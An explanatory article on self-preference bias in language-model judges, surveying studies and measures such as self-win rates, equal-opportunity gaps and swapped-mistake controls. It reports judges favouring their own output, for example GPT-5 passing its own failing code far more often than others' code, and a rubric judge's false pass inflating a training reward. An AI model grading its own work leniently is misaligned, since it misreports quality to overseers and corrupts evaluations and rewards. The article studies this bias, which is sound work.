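# Self-preference in language model judges and the familiarity of a model's own text

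## What is a language model judge, and what does it mean to prefer one's own text?

A large language model (LLM) judge is a model prompted to grade, rank or check text in place of a human rater. LLM judges now do much of this work, and the text they grade often comes from the same model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above other output of equal quality. Researchers have proposed two main causes. A model may be able to recognise its own writing, or that writing may be unusually predictable to it. There is some evidence for both, but some researchers doubt that much preference remains after accounting for the quality of the texts.

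### Why models grade text

Researchers use language models as judges because chatbots give long, free-form answers that have no answer key, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether a strong model could substitute for human raters. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with about 3,000 votes by human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of first-turn votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. By 2026, using a language model as a judge had become the dominant way to evaluate models, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026).

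Judges also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each answer it produces, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not the quality of medical advice. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had a judge assess answers against lists of written criteria and trained models on the results. Their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on a medical benchmark than models trained on a judge's overall marks.

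A third use is self-checking, where a model criticises and revises its own draft. The writer and judge are always the same model, so any leniency towards its own text could make it miss its mistakes.

Most language model judging uses one of three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a number. In rubric-based grading, it answers yes or no to separate criteria, such as whether a reply contains no commas. Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks to the first two formats. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and direct scores can miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes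 rubrics as more granular and easier to interpret than either of the other formats.

Rubric verdicts must be combined into a single number to serve as a reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward as the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight. Suppose a medical rubric has two good criteria, giving the right diagnosis (weight 5) and saying when to seek urgent care (weight 3), and one bad criterion, recommending a dangerous drug (weight 2). An answer that gives the right diagnosis and recommends no dangerous drug, but doesn't mention urgent care, earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly marks the urgent-care criterion as met, the reward becomes 1.0, and training reinforces an answer that left the advice out.

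### Reading a verdict from probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue", "green" or "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not.

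A verdict is just another next token, so researchers can read the probabilities behind it as well as the verdict itself. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked judges to explain their view and then name response A or response B. At the point where the letter was due, they took the probabilities of the two letters and computed

score(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

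If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "A", 0.2 to "B" and the rest to other tokens, response A scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. For yes/no questions, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies the same formula after adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each answer. For a rating from one to five, the score is usually the average of the five numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that assigns 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "5" gives a score of 4.4, although its printed answer would most likely be 4.

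In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared two ways of reading a judge's score: taking the single most likely token, or averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because the single token produces so many ties. They also found that asking the judge to reason first narrows the spread of probabilities, since the score then follows from one line of argument.

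Many current judges do not expose their log-probabilities. According to an error message for GPT-5 models that a user posted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". The same user did obtain some from GPT-5.1, however. Without these probabilities, researchers have to rely on printed verdicts, which hide slight preferences.

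### Why each pair appears in both orders

Judges often favour a text because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with the same model and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so in 23.8%, and in 75% it picked whichever answer came first.

Newer models also change their verdicts when the order of the texts is swapped, and the position they favour varies. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of similar length for 200 newspaper articles. When the judges had to choose, swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts for the least affected judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, and 53% for the most affected, DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges usually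 favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could shift their preference from the first summary to the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict with the order on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose the second text both times on 794 of those pairs, and the first both times on only one.

Position bias is a serious problem for a study of self-preference. A judge that gives 0.8 to whichever answer comes first, and has no other preference, will appear to favour itself strongly if its own text always comes first. When the pair is shown again in the other order, its own text gets 0.2, so the average is 0.5, which correctly indicates no self-preference. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if it is preferred in both orders, and everything else is a tie.

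The choice between the two rules can matter a lot. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's preferences, 58% of GPT-3.5's and 89% of Llama 2's, a small open model from Meta. The strict rule would have left very few verdicts for Llama 2, so they averaged instead. Averaging does not remove another problem, which is that a test of self-preference needs pairs of equal quality, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that position determines the verdict when a judge finds little difference in quality.

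A judge using a rubric sees only one text, so the order of texts can't affect its score, but the order of the score levels in the rubric still can. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave judges five described score levels and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by position would pick each position 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Google's Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite tendency. The bias persisted when the list had only two levels.

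### Favouring, recognising and being told

Researchers usually mean less by the "self" in self-preference than the word suggests. Panickssery and colleagues use it in an empirical sense, to mean that the same underlying model wrote the text and judged it, whether or not that model has any notion of itself. The prompts for the two roles may be quite different. A high mark for a model's own text is not bias if the text deserves it. Pombal and colleagues accordingly describe judges that "unjustly and systematically" favour their own outputs, and they treat a judge that is lenient towards all outputs as a separate case.

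A judge *favours* its own text when it gives that text better marks than it merits. It *recognises* its own text when it can pick it out from text by others, which researchers test with a different question ("which of these did you write?"). A model could do either without the other, and only experiments can show whether recognition causes the favouring. *Being told* that it wrote a text is different from both, because the information is in the prompt and the judge doesn't have to detect anything.

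A label of that kind can change scores by itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models each select 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that no model's writing style could show. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The design cleanly separates the effect of the label from a judge's preference for its own selections, but the judges never saw text in their own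 words, so the lack of preference may not carry over to ordinary writing.

Panickssery and colleagues had earlier tried swapping the labels on real summaries, with less consistent results. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for those two models on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either.

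### Surprise, perplexity and entropy

Familiarity, the second proposed cause of self-preference, can be measured using perplexity. A token's *surprise* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it before seeing it. A token with probability 1 has zero surprise, and less probable tokens have more. A text's *perplexity* is the exponential of its average surprise per token.

For example, a model might give the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The calculation below uses natural logarithms.

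| Token | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Average | | 0.924 |

The perplexity is e^0.924, or 2.52. This means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens at every step. Low perplexity means that the text was easy for that model to predict. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same paragraph can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another. Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text that has low perplexity for them, whoever wrote it, and that they favour their own text because it tends to have low perplexity.

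*Entropy* measures uncertainty before the next token appears. It is the model's expected surprise, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The actual surprise can be very different. If a model gives 0.98 to one token and 0.02 to another, its entropy is only about 0.1, but the surprise is 3.9 if the unlikely token appears. For this reason, G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, track the two separately, recording surprise at the latest token and entropy over the next one. They also distinguish *on-policy* text, which the model itself generated, from *off-policy* text, which came from elsewhere, such as a human author, a web page or another model.

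### The first reports, in 2023

Zheng and colleagues gave the bias an early name, "self-enhancement bias", which they borrowed from social psychology. They compared six models' win rates under different model judges and under human raters. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when humans judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such gain. They did not conclude that the bias was real, because they had little data, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test seemed difficult because it would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

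Later that year, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, reported a broader pattern with older models. They ran 20 automatic evaluators on summaries of 500 news articles from each of two datasets and rescaled each evaluator's scores to run from 0 to 1. The highest scores tended to occur where a model scored its own summaries. The effect was stronger when the evaluator had only the article, and no human-written summary, for comparison.

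These evaluators were not judges in the present sense, because they scored each summary by its log-probability instead of being asked for a verdict. Averaged over the summary's tokens, the log-probability is the average surprise with the sign reversed, so the three-token text above would score −0.924. Such a measure comes close to building in self-preference, because models mostly write text to which they assign high probability. Many of the evaluators also gave higher scores to longer summaries, which makes the result harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings and found that none of the evaluators agreed closely with them, but they considered their human data too limited for a firm conclusion.

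Neither study could separate favouritism from merit. A model that writes better than its rivals should win more often under any competent judge, including itself, and a gap between a judge's overall win rates and those of human raters may reflect poor judging in general. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) supported this doubt. It compared judges' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's, and only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

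## How can favouritism be told apart from being right about one's own work?

A judge that prefers its own answer may be biased, or it may have written the better answer. To tell which, researchers compare the judge's verdicts with an outside standard, such as human votes, the verdicts of other models, or the same judge's treatment of another model's mistakes. The same verdicts can show a large self-preference by one standard and almost none by another.

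### Counting wins

The simplest measure is the raw self-win rate, the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself:

self-win rate = comparisons the judge awards to its own answer / all comparisons that include its own answer.

How often a judge prefers its own answers can't show whether it is biased or just writes better answers, because there is no outside standard to compare against. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. The models then ranked all the answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, and they took first place in 69.3% of all the rankings. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answers above only 30.2% of its rivals' answers. Its answers were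 among the weakest, and the other judges ranked them even lower than it did, so its low rate isn't evidence that it was unbiased.

Models with high self-win rates are often more capable. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, compared 11 models with seven fixed rivals on maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked with an answer key or a test program. Models that got more questions right also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three sets. Wataoka and colleagues calculated a similar measure, the share of pairs a judge awards to itself minus the share it awards to its rival. GPT-4 scored 0.749, the highest of eight models. They warned against treating the score as a sign of unfairness, because it doesn't account for the quality of the answers.

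### Human votes as the standard

The main measure that Wataoka and colleagues proposed comes from research on fairness in automated decisions. A lender's model offers "equal opportunity", for example, if it approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. For a judge, the two groups are its own answers and other models' answers:

gap = P(judge picks its own answer | humans prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | humans prefer the other answer).

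A gap of zero means the judge agrees with humans equally often whether its own answer won or lost, and a positive gap means it agrees more often when its own answer won.

Wataoka and colleagues applied this to conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two models and vote for one. They counted 2,238 pairs in which GPT-4 judged its own answer against another model's. Humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of those pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852, a rate of 0.945. In the other 278 pairs, where humans preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed in only 118, a rate of 0.425. The gap of 0.520 was the largest of the eight models, and three weaker models had negative gaps.

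Many of GPT-4's disagreements with the voters seemed to concern style. For example, one user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that a language model can't see the objects around the user. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

The gap still depends on how often the judge's answers really are better, which is a serious weakness. The following calculation, which is not from Wataoka and colleagues, illustrates this with the counts above. Suppose a judge forms a noisy impression of each pair, as a number on a scale. When GPT-4's answer is better, the numbers follow a bell curve centred on +1, and when it is worse, they follow one centred on −1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so their centres are 2 standard deviations apart, a distance psychologists write as d'. A judge with no expectations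 about which answer is better picks GPT-4's whenever the number is above zero.

Now suppose the judge also takes the record into account. GPT-4's answer is better about seven times as often as it is worse, so a slightly negative impression is more likely to come from noise than from a real defect. The judge makes the fewest errors by moving the cut-off from 0 to −ln(1,960/278)/2, or −0.98.

| | Cut-off at 0 | Cut-off at −0.98 |
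|---|---|---|
| Agreement when GPT-4's answer is better | 84% | 98% |
| Agreement when GPT-4's answer is worse | 84% | 51% |
| Gap | 0 | 0.47 |
| Agreement over all pairs | 84% | 92% |

Using the record makes the judge more accurate overall and also produces a gap of 0.47, almost as large as GPT-4's. The judge needs some cue to which answer comes from the stronger model, such as its polish. But it doesn't favour an answer for being its own, and would favour any other model with the same record just as much.

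GPT-4's actual agreement rates imply noisier impressions, with a separation of about 1.4. A judge that noisy should rely on the record even more, which would produce a gap of about 0.73. GPT-4's gap was only 0.52, smaller than the record alone could justify. That gap is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, though this doesn't show that GPT-4 used an expectation based on the record. GPT-4 also gained very little from reading the answers. It matched the human vote in 88.0% of the pairs, and always choosing GPT-4's answer would have matched it in 87.6%.

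### Subtracting a reference judgement

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed a more direct comparison. Their DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold", or reference, judge) is

DBG = share of pairs the judge awards to itself − share the reference judgement awards to it.

They derive it from a simple model of judging. A judge gives each answer a score equal to its true quality plus any bias the judge has towards it. If δ is the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of the rival answer, and b is the judge's bias towards itself, then

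P(judge prefers its own answer) = σ(δ + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would prefer the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

The model also shows why some outside standard is necessary. A verdict depends only on the sum δ + b. If every quality gap were one unit larger and the bias one unit smaller, the judge would behave the same way, so its verdicts alone cannot reveal the bias, however many we collect. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), this kind of limit is well known in psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, but researchers working on correcting LLM judges often ignore it and report a bias as if the data had determined it.

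Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdict of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the reference. In a contest between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen awarded itself 52.3% of the pairs, Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%, and the reference panel awarded Qwen 54.5%. Because the panel favoured Qwen more than Qwen favoured itself, the gap between Qwen's and Llama's verdicts is not good evidence of self-preference.

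The panel's verdicts are less reliable than the word "gold" suggests. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and human annotators gave it 63%, but the two agreed on the winner in only 74 pairs. The same bias also produces a smaller DBG score when the two answers are far apart in quality. In the model above, a bias of 0.4 adds about 10 percentage points to a judge's self-win rate if the answers are equally good, but only 1.5 points if the judge's own answer is better by three units.

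A more important problem is that opposite errors cancel out. Roytburg and colleagues show this by splitting the difference into two parts:

self-win rate − reference win rate = unearned credit − unrecognised merit.

Unearned credit is the share of all pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse but the judge picks it anyway. Unrecognised merit is the share in which its own answer is better but the judge rejects it. With human votes as the reference, the GPT-4 counts above contain 160 pairs of unearned credit and 108 of unrecognised merit. The net difference is 52 pairs out of 2,238, or 2.3 percentage points. The same verdicts therefore give very different results on different measures:

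| Measure | Calculation from GPT-4's counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw self-win rate | 2,012 / 2,238 | 89.9% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.945 − 0.425 | 0.520 |
| Self-win rate minus reference win rate | 89.9% − 87.6% | 2.3 points |
| Own answer chosen when it is worse | 160 / 278 | 57.6% |

Incompetence can also produce a high DBG score. Suppose a weak model's answers deserve to win 10% of the time, and the model judges at random. It will pick its own answer 50% of the time and get a DBG score of +40 points without favouring its own answers. This may explain a result from Chen, Wang and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5 models of different sizes against Llama 3.1 70B. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7%, compared with 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version. They concluded that larger models are less biased, but a tiny model that rarely beats Llama would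 get a high score from random voting alone.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient judges

Direct scores raise a further difficulty, because a judge may give its own answers higher marks than humans do simply because it gives everyone higher marks. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this by fitting a regression, a formula that predicts each of a judge's scores from several factors at once:

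judge's score = α + δ + β × reference score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error.

Here α is a general starting level, δ is the judge's leniency, and β is how closely its scores follow the reference scores. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-preference. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it, and η allows for differences between qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. In the paper's example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. An answer with a reference score of 0.5 then gets 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

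Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts, and had three trained annotators rate each answer on every quality that applied. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings could explain. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B was harder on its own answers, mainly because it marked them down for faithfulness to the source text. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. A self-preference of about 0.02 was comparable to the difference in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

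This method is stricter than a simple subtraction, but it needs accurate reference scores. Agreement among the three annotators averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but this is easier when most ratings are high. Such noise can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose a judge's scores follow true quality exactly, and its own answers are better than average by 0.1. If half of the variation in the human ratings is noise, the regression will estimate β at about 0.5 instead of 1. It will then attribute only 0.05 of the judge's 0.1 higher score for its own answers to quality, and the other 0.05 to self-preference.

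Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy ratings can inflate their estimates. The risk is greatest for strong models, whose answers are better than average, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest they tested. They got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with other models' ratings, and also when they adjusted for length. This is reassuring, although model ratings have errors too. The method also assumes that the judge and the human raters share the same tastes in matters such as style.

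### Other judges as the standard

Many recent studies have no human ratings and compare each judge with other judges instead. Ansari and colleagues use two such measures, both of which keep the answer the same and change only the judge:

score bias = score from the answer's own judge − average score from the other judges

rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own judge.

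First place is rank 1, so a positive number means in both cases that a judge treats its own answer more favourably than the other judges do. The two measures can nevertheless disagree, with each other and with the raw self-win rate:

| Judge | Self-win rate | Score bias (scale of 0 to 5) | Rank bias (places out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | +2.22 |
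| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | +2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | +0.73 |

The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Terra, which gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. Score bias reflects a judge's general strictness as well as its self-preference, so Ansari and colleagues rely mainly on rank bias. But rank bias has an upper limit, which depends on how highly the other judges rank the same answers. The figures for Opus imply that the other judges ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could raise them by one place at most, and it did so almost every time. Its rank bias of +0.97 is therefore close to the maximum, and comparing it with Sol's +2.94 means little.

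*K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, corrects for strictness while still using scores. It takes the difference between a judge's average score for itself and its average score for the other models, then subtracts the same difference calculated from the other judges' scores. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models in the ranking. Part of this came from Sol's low scores for Claude Opus 5, which averaged 6.40, compared with 8.15 and 8.29 from the other two judges. This kind of measure can't distinguish between a judge raising its own score and lowering a competitor's.

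*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, uses human labels to calculate how much more a judge favours a related model than humans do. It then subtracts the same excess measured for six control judges. If all model judges favour a certain kind of answer more than humans do, the subtraction removes that shared preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a similar controlled comparison to estimate same-family preference.

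Comparing a judge with other judges can show that its opinion of its own work is unusual, but not that it is wrong. A model with unusual standards for medical answers will probably write answers that meet them and rank those answers highly. Whether to call this bias depends on who is right about medicine. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so nobody yet knows whether Sol or its critics were closer to expert opinion.

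### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach is to keep only the pairs in which neither answer deserves to win. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this without human labels. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2,000 answers from 20 other models on a scale of 0 to 10. Answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. The 20 models then judged the equal pairs in both orders, and their bias was

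bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − share of other models' pairs in which it picks a designated answer both times.

The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese open model, to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to prefer other models' answers.

The second term corrects for position bias, but it doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, as Yang and colleagues argue it does. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn, so the term is always half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its tastes. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them a lot will therefore still seem to prefer itself. The "equal" pairs are also only roughly equal, since the two scoring models' scores differed by more than 0.25 on about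 half of the answers.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

The measures so far look at all of a judge's verdicts, or at pairs of equal quality. Harmful self-preference concerns only the cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong or worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured it on questions with definite answers:

harmful propensity = P(judge picks its own answer | its own answer is wrong and the other is right).

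Qwen2.5 72B's harmful propensity, meaning how often it preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong and its rival's was right, was 86% on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On MATH500, when only one of the two answers was correct and the model preferred its own, it was right about 97% of the time. Both MATH500 figures can be high because the model was seldom wrong when its rival was right.

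Roytburg and colleagues point out that even this may not be favouritism, because the measure selects the questions that the judge could not answer. A model that can't solve a problem is likely to be a poor judge of other models' solutions too, and it may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They compare the judge to a student who can't answer a question in their own words and then sees it as multiple choice. The student may do better the second time, but may also be guessing or relying on superficial cues.

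One test defines self-preference as the probability that a judge votes for its own bad answer minus the probability that it votes for another model's equally bad answer.

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a rival's answer, according to an answer key or another reference judgement.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
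3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a different model that also lost to the same rival answer, and repeat the comparison. If several models qualify, average the results.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over all such questions.

On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own bad answers with an average probability of 62.0%. That was 19.3 points higher than when other models' bad answers were swapped in, so it must have voted for those about 42.7% of the time. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore also appeared when none of the answers was its own.

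Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues; those of Chen, Wang and colleagues; and the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. They report that the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 evaluation pairs. This figure matches the unweighted average reduction across 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. That average includes some reductions of more than 100%, where the judge voted for other models' bad answers more often than for its own. Counting those as 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

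The results varied widely between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Vote for own bad answer | Excess over other models' bad answers | Number of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MMLU | 67.6% | +17.1 points | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 46.8% | +7.3 points | 109 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points | 210 |
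| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |
| GPT-4 | XSum summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

The larger Qwen and Llama models kept a substantial excess on MMLU. The excess there was statistically significantly above zero for all five Qwen2.5 models tested, although it was only 2.8 points for the smallest. On MATH500 it was significantly above zero for only two of the 11 judges, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose apparent preference for their own summaries prompted much of this research, were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

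The control also reverses the conclusion that smaller models are more biased. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released for the contests with Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2.5 0.5B voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, both close to chance. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions voted for their own inferior answers only about 25% and 22% of the time, but these rates were 9.2 and 11.9 points higher than their rates for other models' inferior answers. Small models look biased on the simpler measures largely because they can't tell which answer is better. Larger models make fewer bad judgements, but a larger share of them seem to depend on whose answer it is.

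Asking the judge to reason before it votes did not reliably help. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning with five models on MMLU, four of them voted for their own wrong answers more often than before. But the gap between how often they voted for their own wrong answers and for other models' wrong answers shrank for all five. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. On MATH500, the gap grew for three of the five. These comparisons are rough because the sets of wrong answers were much larger in the runs with reasoning, but they show that a judge can become less accurate and less self-preferring at the same time.

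### Are the swapped mistakes equally bad?

The control is the most convincing of these methods because it compares the judge with itself on the same questions, but it still depends on the reference judgements. For maths, code and multiple-choice questions, these come from answer keys and test programs. For open-ended instructions, translation and truthfulness, they come from the same panel of three models that Chen, Wang and colleagues used, and for news summaries from GPT-5. If the reference is wrong, the answer labelled inferior may be the better one, and a judge that votes for it is right. The swap removes some of this error, since the other model's answer may also be mislabelled. GPT-5 also comes from the same developer as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so a preference for models from its own family could affect which of their summaries counted as inferior.

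Strong models also make few mistakes, so the method has the least data on the judges that people most want to test. The 20-point excess for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500, one of the largest in the study, rests on just 20 wrong answers. The models in the study are by now old, and its percentages may not apply to the models of late 2026.

A deeper problem is that two answers count as equally bad if both lost to the same rival answer, even though one might contain a single slip and the other might be nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues checked this in several ways. Across judges and tasks, a judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models whose answers replaced its own, so the replacements came from models of broadly similar ability. Leaving out models from the judge's own family made little difference.

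They also tried two stricter matching methods on the maths, code and multiple-choice tasks. One kept only replacements that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B had a positive excess under every version, while several models with an excess near zero changed sign. But with the two closest models, only Qwen2.5 72B had an excess more than twice its standard error (7.9 points). The evidence that large models favour their own mistakes is therefore weaker when they are compared with models of similar ability.

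Imperfect matching could also explain the negative results for GPT-4. The replacement summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would vote for them more often, and the excess would be negative even if GPT-4 had no bias against its own summaries. When a strong judge is matched with weaker replacements, the excess may be positive without any favouritism, because a strong model's wrong answers may be more plausible than those of other models.

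## How large is the preference in recent models, and what does it distort?

When a program can check the criteria, there is no dispute about which answers failed, so the doubts about human votes and panels of models don't apply. Pombal and colleagues used such criteria to test judges released in 2025. Some showed no self-preference, but GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in unrelated models' code. Estimates of the size of the effect also vary among studies from autumn 2026 on medical answers, complaint handling and news summaries.

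### How often judges pass their own failures

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models answer the same tasks from three benchmarks, and each model then graded all twelve sets of answers, one criterion at a time. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The researchers used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass each test. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Programs supplied the correct verdicts for IFEval and LiveCodeBench. For HealthBench, the researchers used the majority vote of five large models from different families.

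Their measure compares two rates:

false-pass rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all failed criteria

ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own output / average false-pass rate on unrelated models' output.

A judge that is equally lenient with everyone gets a ratio of 1. Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated.

| Judge | Code: own failures passed | Code: others' failures passed | Code: ratio | Medical: own failures passed | Medical: others' failures passed | Medical: ratio |
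|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 11.2% | 12.5% | 0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.1 |

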